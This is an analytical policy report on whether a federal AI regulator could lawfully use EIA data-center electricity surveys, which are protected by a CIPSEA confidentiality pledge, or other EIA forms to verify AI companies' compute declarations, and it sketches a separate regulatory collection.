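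The clause gave EIA back a choice that the 1991 opinion had denied it. EIA can keep survey answers from enforcement agencies by placing the survey under the pledge. It must do this before it collects the data, because the clause protects only information acquired under a pledge.

The 1991 reading still applies to data collected without the pledge, because Congress left section 12(f) in place and limited its effect only for pledged data. EIA still had its summary of the opinion on its website in October 2004, almost two years after CIPSEA passed. If the figure of 900 gigawatt-hours came from an EIA form without the pledge, a federal AI regulator could request it for official use, without a subpoena, and compare it with the company's declaration. Under the 1991 reading, EIA would have to comply with the request.

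State regulators could not do the same, because section 12(f) covers only federal agencies and officials, committees of Congress, and courts that issue an order. Only states have passed frontier AI laws so far, so the officials with the most immediate use for the figures would not be covered. A federal agency might pass the data on to a state, but EIA's 1979 criteria would generally have forbidden that, and section 12(f) requires disclosure in a manner that preserves confidentiality.

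### The argument since 2025

President Trump revived the general case for sharing data in the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which he signed on March 20. The order identifies barriers between agencies' data as a cause of duplication and undetected fraud, much as the FTC had complained about duplication in 1953. It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, and to remove guidance that prevents agencies from sharing them.

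The order gives officials access to a broad range of records for a narrower purpose, identifying and eliminating waste, fraud and abuse. Its opening section also mentions overpayments. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), gives the same purpose. A false compute declaration might count as fraud in a loose sense, particularly if a company made it to win a federal contract. But the order does not direct agencies to check what private companies tell regulators, and it does not mention AI or statistical surveys.

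The order also applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so it cannot give access to answers that CIPSEA protects. The President can withdraw guidance and earlier executive orders, but he cannot repeal a statute. For EIA data collected without the pledge, the order adds little to section 12(f), which already covers any official use. At EIA, it might mainly discourage officials from adding obstacles, such as a long internal review of each request.

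Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have made a different argument, specific to data centers. In a March 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they urged EIA to require data centers and other large electricity users to report every year. They wanted the data partly for planning the grid and partly to hold companies to their promises. Earlier that month, seven technology companies had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "build, bring, or buy" the electricity their new demand requires and to pay for upgrades to power delivery. This pledge is unrelated to the confidentiality pledge on a survey form.

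The senators asked for hourly, annual and peak electricity use, the prices companies pay, and the cost of grid upgrades, among other things. They also asked how much energy AI servers use compared with general cloud computing. That breakdown is closer to what a compute declaration would cover than a site's total consumption is, because it separates AI work from everything else in the building.

They wanted the information made public so that legislators, utilities and customers could judge whether the companies had kept their word. They did not ask EIA to check compute declarations, share its answers with an AI regulator or take action against anyone. Publishing the figures by company could be more useful for enforcement than official-use disclosure, because a state regulator, who cannot use section 12(f), could read them.

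The senators' plan could give enforcement agencies access to the data even if EIA did not publish it, though the senators did not request this. They pointed out that EIA can already require reports from major energy consumers under the 1974 act, which also contains section 12(f). If EIA used that power on a form without a confidentiality pledge, it would have to give the answers to any federal agency that requested them for official use.

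EIA's November 2026 proposal would prevent this by placing the data-center survey under a CIPSEA pledge, but it would also make the survey much less useful for the senators' second purpose. EIA could publish totals for a region or an industry, which might show that data centers as a group were adding more demand than new supply, but would not show which of the seven companies had failed to pay for its share.

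## The case for a separate regulatory collection

A regulator could collect electricity figures from companies itself instead of using EIA's survey. It would tell companies on the form that it will use their answers to check compute declarations and may bring a case based on what it finds. EIA would continue its survey under its confidentiality pledge.

Supporters of this approach argue that statisticians and enforcers don't need to share a form. A company that fills in a regulatory form knows beforehand that its answers may be used for enforcement, and can have its lawyers check every figure. The government can learn how much electricity the company used without breaking a promise of confidentiality.

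A second form might even help keep EIA's survey responses confidential. A later law can override CIPSEA, and a regulator with no other source of electricity data would have a strong reason to ask Congress to open EIA's files. The regulator's form could also collect more useful data, because it could ask about the months in which a company trained a model. EIA plans to ask only once a year about the previous year, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

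The main weakness, which FTC staff saw in the 1950s, is that companies may answer an enforcement agency less candidly. The approach therefore works only if the regulator can check the answers.

### The power to ask

EIA can already demand data from anyone engaged in "major energy consumption". A site that uses 900 gigawatt-hours a year would surely qualify, since it draws about 103 megawatts on average, as much as 80,000 American homes. But under the same provision, quoted in the senators' letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the data must be "necessary or appropriate for the proper exercise of functions under this chapter", and those functions concern energy.

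EIA could justify asking how much electricity AI servers use, because the answer helps forecast demand. It would struggle to justify asking how many operations a training run took, because, unlike the questions in *Shell Oil*, that question has no obvious use in energy policy.

Official-use disclosure under section 12(f) would not solve this problem. Even on an EIA form without a pledge, every question would need an energy purpose, so the form might leave out the questions the regulator most wanted.

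Other agencies have powers that only partly suit such a collection. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demand information from sources of emissions, for enforcement among other purposes. In 2023, eight members of Congress urged EPA to use this power to require disclosures from cryptocurrency mines (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Section 114 would be better suited to collecting data on a data center's gas turbines than on the electricity it buys from the grid. The Defense Production Act was a closer fit, but the reporting scheme that President Biden based on it ended when his successor revoked the executive order behind it.

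A new statute would be a sounder basis. It would need to specify what companies must report, the purpose of collecting that information and which officials may use it. The FRONTIER Act would put a Commerce Department official in charge of large developers. That official is an obvious candidate to collect the information, though Congress would have to add that duty to the bill.

### Notice, approval and separate files

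If Congress gave the job to EIA, CIPSEA would require the agency to "clearly distinguish" any data it collected for nonstatistical purposes and to tell the public, before collecting them, that the data could be used that way (44 U.S.C. 3572(d)).

EIA must give notice before it collects the data, so it cannot convert an existing survey. It could not collect answers under the pledge in 2027 and announce in 2028 that a regulator may read them. The section also covers only nonstatistical collections "authorized by law", so notice alone does not give EIA the authority to run one. Under White House guidance, respondents must also understand the nonstatistical uses and that CIPSEA does not protect the collection.

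Section 3572(d) binds only statistical agencies. An AI regulator would face a similar duty under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to explain on their forms why they want the information, how they will use it and whether people must answer. The regulator would need its own form and OMB approval for it, which lasts at most three years. Without a valid OMB number on the form, the regulator could not penalise a company for failing to respond.

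A regulator would usually still need approval even if fewer than ten companies had trained a model above a high compute threshold. The act covers only identical questions put to ten or more people, but OMB's rules presume that a form addressed to most of an industry reaches that many, and they treat a general regulation as always doing so.

The two collections would also need separate files and staff. OMB's 1997 confidentiality order (Federal Register 1997) accepted either giving statistical work to a purely statistical agency or keeping it distinct from other functions inside one agency. The second option is harder in practice. If a company reports 900 gigawatt-hours on a survey form and then 410 on a regulatory form, CIPSEA forbids an EIA analyst who has seen the first number to use it to question the second, but the analyst would still remember it. It would be simpler to bar anyone who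 sees survey answers from working on the regulatory form.

The regulator would also have to build its own list of sites, because a list that EIA compiled from answers given under a confidentiality pledge would probably be protected. It could start with utility records and building permits, and it could also buy data. The Congressional Research Service mentions two property firms, Cushman & Wakefield and Baxtel, that publish reports on data centers and their power needs.

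### Meters, audits and signatures

Statisticians can accept an error in one company's answer if errors across the survey roughly cancel out. But a regulator deciding whether that company lied needs that answer to be accurate, so the regulator's form must require better evidence.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.25, a site that consumes 900 gigawatt-hours uses 720 of them for computing. If the operator reports a PUE of 1.5 instead, computing appears to use only 600. The operator could hide 120 gigawatt-hours of computing this way without changing the total on its electricity bill. The regulator would therefore need meter readings for the computing equipment itself, and a rule about where in the building the operator takes them.

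A separate collection would also need a right to inspect meters and records, and a second source to compare them with. The Clean Cloud Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would collect data from data centers, cryptocurrency mines and the utilities that supply them. An operator could not understate its grid purchases without contradicting its utility's data.

A senior officer would have to sign a certification that the figures were accurate, which would make that officer responsible for them, and the company would have to keep the supporting records for several years. Knowingly lying to any federal agency, including EIA, is already a crime, but a statistical survey mainly lacks a way to detect the lie and use it against the company in a compute case. A regulatory statute could also add civil penalties for careless errors, which are easier to prove than deliberate ones.

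### Business secrets and constitutional limits

Without a statistical pledge, companies would rely on the public-records exemption for confidential business information and on the Trade Secrets Act. Those laws can prevent rivals from seeing a company's chip inventory, but they don't prevent an official with authority to use it from doing so. Congress or the regulator should therefore decide in advance which answers to publish, which to keep secret, and which agencies may see the secret ones.

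*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows why it matters to decide how data may be used before collecting it. A pesticide maker objected when EPA used and disclosed trade secrets that the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of property, for which the government must pay, if the law had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data. It rejected the claim for data submitted after Congress changed the rules, because by then the company knew what EPA might do. An AI company would have a much weaker claim if it knew how its data might be used when it filed a form than if Congress later removed the confidentiality of its survey answers.

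The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, allows agencies to compel much reporting. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for special reports from salt producers. The Court asked whether the agency had the authority, whether the demand was definite enough and whether the information was reasonably relevant. Routine reports on a site's electricity should pass this test if a statute authorises them.

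A very broad demand for data might be unconstitutional. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required home-rental platforms to hand over data on every listing each month, finding that collection this broad was probably unconstitutional. A compute regulator would be on safer legal ground if it limited its form to large sites, asked only for facts relevant to a declaration, and let companies object before they faced a penalty.

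Corporations cannot refuse to report by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. They could object under the First Amendment, particularly if they had to publish their answers. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The objection would be weaker against a confidential collection of meter readings, because companies would not have to give opinions on a disputed subject or address the public.

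### Factories that report twice

Many American factories have reported much the same facts to a regulator and to statisticians for more than a decade. Large industrial sites report their annual emissions to EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began with 2010 emissions. The reporting threshold for many of them is 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. EIA collects data on energy use from a sample of factories through its Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey. The survey has traditionally run every four years, and in May EIA (2026) proposed an annual version with its own form, EIA-847.

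A factory that burns a trillion British thermal units (Btu) of natural gas in a year reports 53,060 tonnes of carbon dioxide to EPA, based on EPA's standard factor of 53.06 kilograms per million Btu. If the factory is in the survey sample, it also reports the trillion Btu to the statisticians.

The two reports have different legal consequences. A company representative certifies the figures in the EPA report under penalty of law, and the company keeps records for at least three years. EPA runs automated checks, asks about anomalies and can inspect the site. A company that finds a substantial error generally has 45 days to correct it. Breaking the reporting rules violates the Clean Air Act. EPA publishes each site's emissions by name because that act does not let companies keep emissions data secret, though the agency can withhold other details.

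The survey answer goes only into published totals. The Census Bureau has traditionally collected the survey for EIA, under a census law that also restricts answers to statistical use. If the factory had reported on the survey that it burned 1.4 trillion Btu, the statisticians could not have alerted EPA, which would have had to find the discrepancy in the factory's own gas records.

Anyone can divide the published emissions by EPA's emission factor and recover the energy use, in trillion Btu, that the statisticians must keep secret. This does not break the survey's confidentiality promise, which restricts what the statisticians do with respondents' answers but does not stop another agency from lawfully obtaining the same fact elsewhere.

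EPA's programme is a limited comparison for AI because it covers a site's own emissions, not the electricity it buys. It also leaves out emergency generators, so most data centers on the grid would barely appear in its data. A site that generated 900 gigawatt-hours a year with its own gas turbines would emit several hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide, far above the reporting threshold.

The programme is also politically fragile. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for most industries, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not require the collection and that the agency does not need it for its legal duties. Factory reporting may now be a useful example of how to design a programme, but less so of how to make one last. EPA had built it largely on a general power to demand information, which a later administration could stop using. A compute collection would be harder to abandon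 if its statute said that the regulator "shall" collect the data.

### The European database

In the European Union, by contrast, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report every year to a European database. This threshold is half the one megawatt that EIA proposed. Operators first reported in September 2024.

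They report the site's total energy use and the share that went to computing equipment, along with water use, waste heat and renewable energy. They also report the capacity of their servers and storage. These capacity figures are closer to a compute declaration than anything on an ordinary energy bill, though the way capacity is measured suits general-purpose servers better than AI chips.

The European Commission publishes national and EU totals but must keep figures for individual sites confidential. The database resembles a statistical survey in this way, but its purpose is to support a scheme for rating data centers' sustainability. The 2024 regulation does not appear to expressly ban using the data for enforcement, as CIPSEA does, or to expressly permit using it to check AI companies' declarations.

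The Commission both runs the energy database and enforces the AI Act, under which it can obtain a model's training compute and estimated energy use. If its AI officials asked for a site's energy figures, the answer would depend on how lawyers read the confidentiality rule and the database's purpose. An American statute could avoid that dispute by stating whether officials may compare sites' energy figures with the figures AI developers declare.

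### EIA or a regulator

EIA has an advantage as collector because it is learning how to question data centers. In its April reply to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) described voluntary pilot studies that asked about topics including electricity consumption, on-site generation, cooling and servers. It defined a data center to include part of a building, and planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states to refine its questions.

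A separate regulatory collection would put EIA's neutrality at risk. A data-center operator might receive two forms from EIA in the same year, one promising that no regulator will use the answers and the other warning that a regulator will. A lawyer could explain the difference, but a site manager might remember only that EIA helps regulators bring cases. Section 3563 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Statistical agencies*) also requires EIA to be objective, and companies might doubt that it is if it were checking them for another agency.

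A regulator would start with less expertise than EIA, but it could gain that expertise without access to EIA's files. EIA's staff could help it define a data center, choose measuring points and test draft questions. Antitrust officials helped EIA design a statistical form in the 1970s. This time EIA would help the regulator, and it would not need to share any company's survey answers. The regulator should own the new form, hold the answers and decide whether to investigate.

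### A draft notice and form

The form's notice might read as follows:

> This is a regulatory report, not a statistical survey, and the confidentiality pledge on Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys does not cover it. The law named above requires you to complete it. We will compare your answers with your compute declarations and your electricity supplier's records. We may use your answers to investigate your company, impose a penalty or bring a court case, and may share them for these purposes with the agencies listed on the back. We will publish only the items marked "public". You must keep your supporting records for five years and show them to our inspectors on request. If you think a question is unlawful or too broad, you may ask for an independent review before the deadline. We ask you not to attach your EIA survey form. A knowingly false answer is a crime, and a careless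 one may lead to a civil penalty.

The form would need fields along these lines:

| Field | What the operator reports | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, owner, operator and main computing tenants | Yes, except tenants |
| Grid electricity | Monthly reading from each meter, with the supplier's account number | Annual total only |
| On-site power | Fuel burned and electricity generated each month | Annual total only |
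| Computing equipment | Monthly electricity use and the point of measurement | No |
| AI servers | Electricity use, split between training models and running them | No |
| AI chips | Number of each type, with dates of installation and removal | No |
| Related declarations | Reference number of each compute declaration that covers work at the site | No |
| Estimates | Any figure without a meter reading, and the method behind it | No |
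| Certification | Name and position of the senior officer who signs | Yes |

The regulator needs the tenant and declaration fields because a developer may train a model in several buildings and may share those buildings with other developers. Without those fields, the regulator could know exactly how much electricity a building uses and still not know whose declaration to compare it with.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

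Several recent proposals would require more disclosure from data centers, but none of those described here is designed to check compute declarations.

The Clean Cloud Act goes furthest towards regulatory use. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would authorize EPA and EIA to collect data on each facility's annual energy consumption and electricity supply. The government would use the data to set fees, and EPA would work with EIA to monitor compliance with part of the act. Some of the data would have to be published. The bill shows that Congress can write regulatory uses into a collection from the start, although this one would involve EIA directly in enforcement.

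In January 2026 two House Democrats introduced the Data Center Transparency Act and a second bill on data centers. They argued that the bills would help control rising electricity costs (Portuondo, 2026, *Democrats target data centers' energy, water use*).

In *Information Is Power*, published in June 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov wants Congress to direct and fund a mandatory EIA survey that separates computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and splits AI work between training and inference (running finished models). EIA would combine and anonymise the answers before publishing them. Maksimov cites a 2024 finding that only one of 13 large operators, Google, publicly reported the electricity use of its AI hardware.

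The paper does not propose using the survey for enforcement. For the grid, Maksimov proposes something closer to a separate regulatory collection. Large electricity users would register with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards, and would have to supply technical models and real-time consumption profiles that grid operators would use to prevent blackouts. The plan would send statistical answers to EIA and operational data to bodies that can act on it. A compute regulator might want a similar arrangement, though for a different purpose.

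Grid regulators have begun to move toward such a collection. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved requiring utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more, and NERC has proposed reliability standards for computing sites of that size.

*Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026) reports that Congress has also approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and sent it to the President. The bill would require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). EIA would also have to revise Form 861, its annual survey of the electricity industry, to cover computing sites, according to 商傳媒. Utility sales figures are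 useful because they do not come from the AI company, but a utility's total for all its data-center customers would not show how much one site used.

### The cost of asking twice

Companies would object that they already answer EIA's surveys and should not have to report the same facts again. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must certify that a new form does not unnecessarily duplicate information reasonably accessible to it. The regulator has a good argument that its form meets this test, because CIPSEA bars the use of EIA's survey answers for enforcement. Some of the numbers would be the same, but the regulator could not lawfully use the ones EIA holds.

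The added work also looks modest. According to Voltgrid News, EIA estimates that its 1,400 respondents would spend 12,200 hours a year on the survey, or just under nine hours each, at a cost of about $1.16 million. If a regulator surveyed only the 100 largest sites, with a form that took four times as long, the extra burden would be about 3,500 hours, or some $330,000 at EIA's hourly rate. New meters and outside audits could cost far more than the paperwork, but any scheme that seriously tested companies' figures would impose those costs.

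Common definitions would save some effort, because a company could prepare its annual electricity total once and enter it on both forms. Congress could also let EIA take the overlapping figures from the regulator. The principle of functional separation allows sharing in that direction. EIA could then drop those questions for the largest sites and keep the rest of its survey under its confidentiality pledge.

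That shortcut would make the national statistics depend on answers companies gave to an enforcement agency. If some companies misstated their figures to match their compute declarations, the errors would enter EIA's totals. EIA could avoid this by still asking its own questions, but the largest companies would then have to report twice.

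## Which data-center energy data the pledge covers

A federal AI regulator could not lawfully use a company's answers to EIA's proposed data-center survey to check the company's compute declaration. In principle, it could use what the same company reports on several other EIA forms. EIA decides for each form whether to promise that answers will be used only for statistics, so the same fact about a data center can be off limits to the regulator in one EIA file and public in another.

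Suppose the site that uses 900 gigawatt-hours a year generates all of that electricity with its own gas turbines. Its operator would report that use on the new survey under a CIPSEA pledge, but would probably also have to report the turbines' output on a power-plant form that carries no such pledge. EIA publishes most answers to that form plant by plant. If the site instead bought its electricity from a utility, EIA's existing forms would include it only in the utility's total sales.

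### The surveys under the pledge

EIA reports each year on the surveys its CIPSEA pledge covers. The lists for 2012 and 2018 have the same eleven form numbers, although by 2018 EIA had suspended one of the surveys and expanded another from natural gas production to include crude oil.

Nine of the eleven surveys used the full pledge in both years. The other two, weekly telephone surveys of gasoline and diesel prices, used a shorter one. In the 2018 short pledge, EIA left out the name of the act and the sentence about consent. It still told respondents that their answers were confidential by law and would be used only for statistical purposes. Under the White House guidance, that wording is enough for CIPSEA to apply.

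EIA does not seem to reserve the pledge for the most sensitive facts. The pledge covers the gasoline survey, which collects filling station prices that any driver can read from the road. A competitor could learn a good deal about a power plant's costs from its monthly fuel use, but no electric power survey is on either list. History probably explains the pledge's coverage better than sensitivity does, since many of EIA's surveys began partly to support energy regulation.

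The pledge covers two surveys of energy users, one of homes and one of commercial buildings. EIA's factory survey is not on the lists, presumably because the Census Bureau collected the data.

The commercial buildings survey, Form EIA-871, is the closest thing EIA has to a data-center survey. It samples buildings such as offices, shops and hospitals, and the sample can include a data center. An enforcement agency could not use that data center's response. The agency would also be unlikely to find the site it wanted, because the survey covers a small fraction of the country's buildings and EIA has run it only once every several years.

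The proposed data-center survey would become the annual part of the same programme of commercial energy statistics, according to Voltgrid News. The CIPSEA pledge is therefore an unsurprising choice, since EIA would be giving data centers the protection it already gives other commercial buildings.

### The 2026 pilots

EIA tested its questions in three voluntary pilot studies before proposing the national survey. The pilots, announced on March 25, 2026, covered Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). EIA had identified 196 companies operating data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. Companies in Texas and Washington state would answer online, and EIA would interview those in the Northern Virginia and DC area in person.

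The pilots relied on a generic clearance, a standing OMB approval that lets an agency run small tests without seeking separate approval for each. This clearance required that answers be voluntary. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote to Senator Warren in April that the agency would use the answers to improve its questionnaires and procedures. The answers would not count as official statistics, but EIA could still use them in research reports and white papers (EIA 2026).

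Those uses seem statistical, but CIPSEA protects answers only if the agency also promised confidentiality when it collected them. EIA does not say in the announcement or the letter what it promised. An enforcement agency cannot use the answers if the questionnaire carried the CIPSEA pledge. But if it carried only a general assurance about trade secrets, any federal agency could request them for official use under the 1991 reading of the law. A company that took part can check its form to see which promise EIA made.

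Even without a pledge, the answers would make poor evidence against a company. EIA asked about some facts a compute regulator would want, including electricity consumption, servers and power usage effectiveness (PUE). But each company received only a subset of the questions, chosen for its site's location. A regulator might learn one site's electricity use but not how much of it went to computing, and would learn nothing about the company's sites elsewhere. Companies with something to hide could also have declined to take part.

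### Form EIA-872

EIA published its proposal for the national survey on November 27, 2026. It followed the normal approval process, after using the emergency process for a cryptocurrency-mining survey that it had to drop in 2024. Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least one megawatt. IT design capacity is the power a site's computing equipment is designed to draw, so the threshold does not depend on how busy the site is.

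One megawatt is a low threshold for AI. Equipment drawing a steady megawatt all year would use 8.76 gigawatt-hours. With a PUE of 1.25, the example site uses 720 gigawatt-hours for computing, about 82 times as much. The survey would therefore cover practically any site where a company might train a very large model, along with many smaller sites unrelated to such training.

About 1,400 respondents would file for the first time in 2027. According to Voltgrid News, EIA described the content as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but did not list the questions in its notice. The pilots are the best indication of what EIA will ask.

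Under EIA's definition, a campus whose buildings share power and cooling counts as one facility, according to 商傳媒. If such a campus files a single answer, the figure could combine electricity used by several AI developers, and even an official with full access could not divide it among them.

EIA intends to publish the results only as aggregates, under CIPSEA, which implies that it will print the CIPSEA pledge on the form. If it does, neither an AI regulator nor EIA's own staff could use a company's answer to check its compute declaration.

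It is not yet certain whether companies will have to respond. In April, Abbey called the pilots a necessary step toward "a nationwide mandatory survey", but the November notice does not state whether responses would be mandatory, as Voltgrid News points out. EIA has the legal power to require them, and the poor response to its 2021 pilot study gives it a good reason to. EIA will have to state on the final form whether companies must respond.

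Before it sends out the form, EIA could also decide to collect some or all of the answers without the pledge. It could not easily send the form out before late February, because comments on the proposal are open until January 26, 2027, and a second round of comments has to follow before OMB can approve the form.

Supporters of company-level accountability have a reason to ask for that, because published totals can't be used to hold individual companies accountable. When EIA announced its plans in April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), called the information necessary to hold data-center companies accountable. EIA could try to satisfy both sides by pledging confidentiality for only some questions, but it would have to mark clearly which ones were covered, and a company might not trust a form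 that protected only some of its answers.

### Power plants: Forms EIA-860 and EIA-923

EIA runs its electric power surveys on different terms. In August 2025, when it sought to renew the ten surveys for three years, EIA estimated in the Federal Register that they had almost 30,000 respondents. On the main forms, EIA has long told companies that the government may use their answers for regulatory and law-enforcement purposes. It publishes most of the data by plant or by utility.

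EIA withholds a few items from the public, such as what some privately owned plants pay for fuel. These items are still not covered by the CIPSEA pledge, so a federal agency can request them for official use. In 2025, EIA proposed ending a survey of solar-panel shipments and expanding the lists of power plants that must report, but it proposed no change to confidentiality.

State regulators, who cannot use official-use disclosure, can at least download the published figures.

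Form EIA-860 is an inventory of generators at power plants of at least one megawatt. Plants report each generator they have and any they plan to start operating, up to ten years ahead. A monthly version, Form EIA-860M, covers new generators due within the next 12 months. If a data center has its own power plant, these forms show how much electricity the site could generate.

Turbine capacity does not show how much electricity a site used. Turbines with a combined capacity of 150 megawatts could produce up to 1,314 gigawatt-hours in a year, but the site might need 900, or only 400. Operators also install spare turbines so that they can repair one without shutting down, so a plant that looks too large for the declared computing is at most a reason to ask questions.

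Form EIA-923 comes closer to measuring actual consumption. About 3,600 plants report their electricity generation and fuel use every month, and about 11,100 report once a year. Some plants that do not belong to a utility also complete a supplement on where their electricity came from and where it went (its "source and disposition"). A data center that owned its turbines might have to report there how much power it generated, took from the grid and used on site.

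For such a site, a regulator might be able to get the 900 gigawatt-hour figure, or one close to it, from Form EIA-923 without seeing the answer to the data-center survey. As with the factories that report to both EPA and EIA, the pledge on one form would not protect the same figure on the other.

What Form EIA-923 shows about a data center depends on who owns the turbines. Many data centers buy power from a separate company that builds a plant next door. The form would then describe the power company's plant, which might also sell electricity to other customers. The power-plant forms have also traditionally covered only plants connected to the grid. A data center that used more electricity than a small city might not appear on them if it ran entirely on its own isolated turbines.

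### Utilities: Form EIA-861

Data centers that buy electricity from the grid appear only indirectly on Form EIA-861, where utilities and other sellers report each year how much they sold to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers. Data centers mostly fall into the commercial group, along with supermarkets and office buildings. About 1,700 companies complete the full form, a similar number of small ones complete a shorter version, and a sample of 650 also reports monthly.

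Even so, a total can reveal roughly how much electricity one customer uses if that customer dominates it. If a rural cooperative sold 200 gigawatt-hours to commercial customers in the year before a data center opened and 1,100 in its first full year, an outsider could estimate the site's use at around 900. Other businesses' use would have changed too, but it would have had to more than triple for the data center to have used only 400. The method would fail for a utility that served dozens of data centers, because nobody could tell from its total which site had grown.

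Form EIA-861 is widely treated as public data. A May 2026 draft bill from Representative Mackenzie's office (2026) would have EIA use publicly available data to study what drives electricity costs, including the effect of data centers, and it lists Form EIA-861 as the first source.

EIA also collects hourly figures, on Form EIA-930, from the 63 organisations that balance electricity supply and demand across the contiguous United States. Hourly data could help identify when a training run began, but each organisation reports demand for its whole area. A data center drawing 103 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand caused by the weather.

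### The bill that would change Form EIA-861

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 would make the utility figures more useful. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19 (Edwards). The House passed H.R. 2347, the bill that contains the act, by 249 to 176 on December 1 (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026). As of December 3, President Trump had not yet signed the act (Sweeney, *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

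Utilities would report their sales to data centers separately, and EIA would have to add computing sites to Form EIA-861. Edwards relied on a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, for these provisions, and 商傳媒 relied on a report by the legal publisher JD Supra.

Neither account mentions a confidentiality rule for the new figures. Unless the act contains one or EIA adds a pledge, the existing terms of Form EIA-861 would presumably apply. EIA could then publish each utility's sales to data centers, and a federal agency could use the figures for enforcement.

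The rest of the act makes a statistics-only pledge seem unlikely. It would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Officials applying that rule would want to know how much electricity the sites had bought, but a CIPSEA pledge would stop them from using EIA's figures to decide what a particular utility or customer owed.

The new figures would be most revealing where a utility had only one data center. The utility's data-center total would equal that site's purchases, so the form would show the 900 gigawatt-hours directly. The data center's operator might object, because it had not filled in the form or agreed to anything. EIA could withhold the figure from the public, as it does with some fuel costs. That would keep the figure from competitors and state regulators, but a federal AI regulator could still request it.

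### The forms compared

The table assumes that the officials who want the data work for a federal agency and have an official use for them.

| Form | What it covers | Level of detail | Protection | Is enforcement use lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-872 (proposed) | Energy use and features of data centers of at least 1 megawatt | One site or campus, each year | CIPSEA pledge | No |
| 2026 pilots | Electricity use, servers, cooling and other features | At least one site per company, with only some of the questions | Depends on what the questionnaire promised | Only if there was no CIPSEA pledge |
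| EIA-871 | Energy use in a sample of commercial buildings | One building, every several years | CIPSEA pledge | No |
| EIA-860 | Existing and planned generators | One generator, each year, with monthly updates | Mostly public | Yes |
| EIA-923 | Electricity generated, fuel burned and, for some plants, electricity used on site | One plant, each month or year | Mostly public, with some items withheld | Yes, including withheld items |
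| EIA-861 (now) | Electricity sales by type of customer | One utility, each year | Public | Yes |
| EIA-861 (under the bill) | Sales to data centers, reported separately | One utility, each year | Probably the same as now | Probably yes |
| EIA-930 | Electricity demand | One region, each hour | Public | Yes |

Of these forms, only EIA-872 would regularly record the electricity use of an individual data center that takes its power from the grid. A regulator may lawfully use the other forms, but they would usually show only the total for a utility or region. A regulator could learn more about data centers with their own power plants, because their generators already place them in surveys that the pledge doesn't cover.

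EIA will probably want to match answers to the new survey with the power-plant forms, to catch errors and avoid counting the same electricity twice. CIPSEA allows this because it serves a statistical purpose. The pledge would protect the survey answers in the combined file, so EIA could not give a regulator any version that would let someone infer them. The power-plant forms themselves would remain as open as before, but the regulator would have to find out for itself which plant supplied which data center.

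## What a regulator could still lawfully do

Suppose a data center's operator reports 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity to EIA's new survey, under the CIPSEA pledge, but the computing it declared would use only 300. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a second tenant in the building. EIA cannot investigate the gap for the regulator, but the regulator and EIA's staff have other options, some of them lawful.

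### Questions, tips and false answers

EIA's staff may ask the operator whether 900 is correct, because the U.S. Code's definition of a statistical purpose includes the procedures used to produce a statistic. If the compute declaration is public, it could probably be their reason for calling, as a utility's sales figures might be. If the operator typed 900 instead of 300, EIA corrects its total, and the confidentiality pledge also covers the new answer. If the operator confirms the 900, EIA's check is finished, and staff who then pressed the operator to amend its declaration would be doing the regulator's job.

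The staff may not alert the regulator, even without giving the number, and an employee who knowingly did so would risk prosecution.

Section 3564(g), the exception for prosecuting companies that lie to EIA, would rarely help the regulator. If the 900 is true, the operator has not lied to EIA. If the operator invented the 900 and the site used only 300, EIA could refer the case, but the compute declaration would then be consistent with the site's real electricity use.

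The exception for prosecuting false survey answers could matter if a company used 1,200 gigawatt-hours, reported 900 to EIA and declared computing that would use 300. Prosecutors could obtain the survey answer to prosecute the false report to EIA, and the figure might come out in open court, where an AI regulator could see it. But prosecutors could not properly request the file to build a compute case, because the exception permits disclosure only for prosecuting false survey answers.

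### Making the regulator's employee an agent

EIA could lawfully make one of the regulator's employees its agent. CIPSEA's definition of an agent includes people who work under the authority of another government entity, if that entity has signed an agreement with the statistical agency. Agents may do only statistical work, so the employee could help estimate how much electricity AI training uses nationwide, but could not tell colleagues about the gap between 900 and 300 or use it to open a case.

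Agents normally do work that is very different from investigation. EIA's 2016 CIPSEA report lists 28 contractor employees in data collection or management, 95 in processing, analysis or design, and 69 in information technology.

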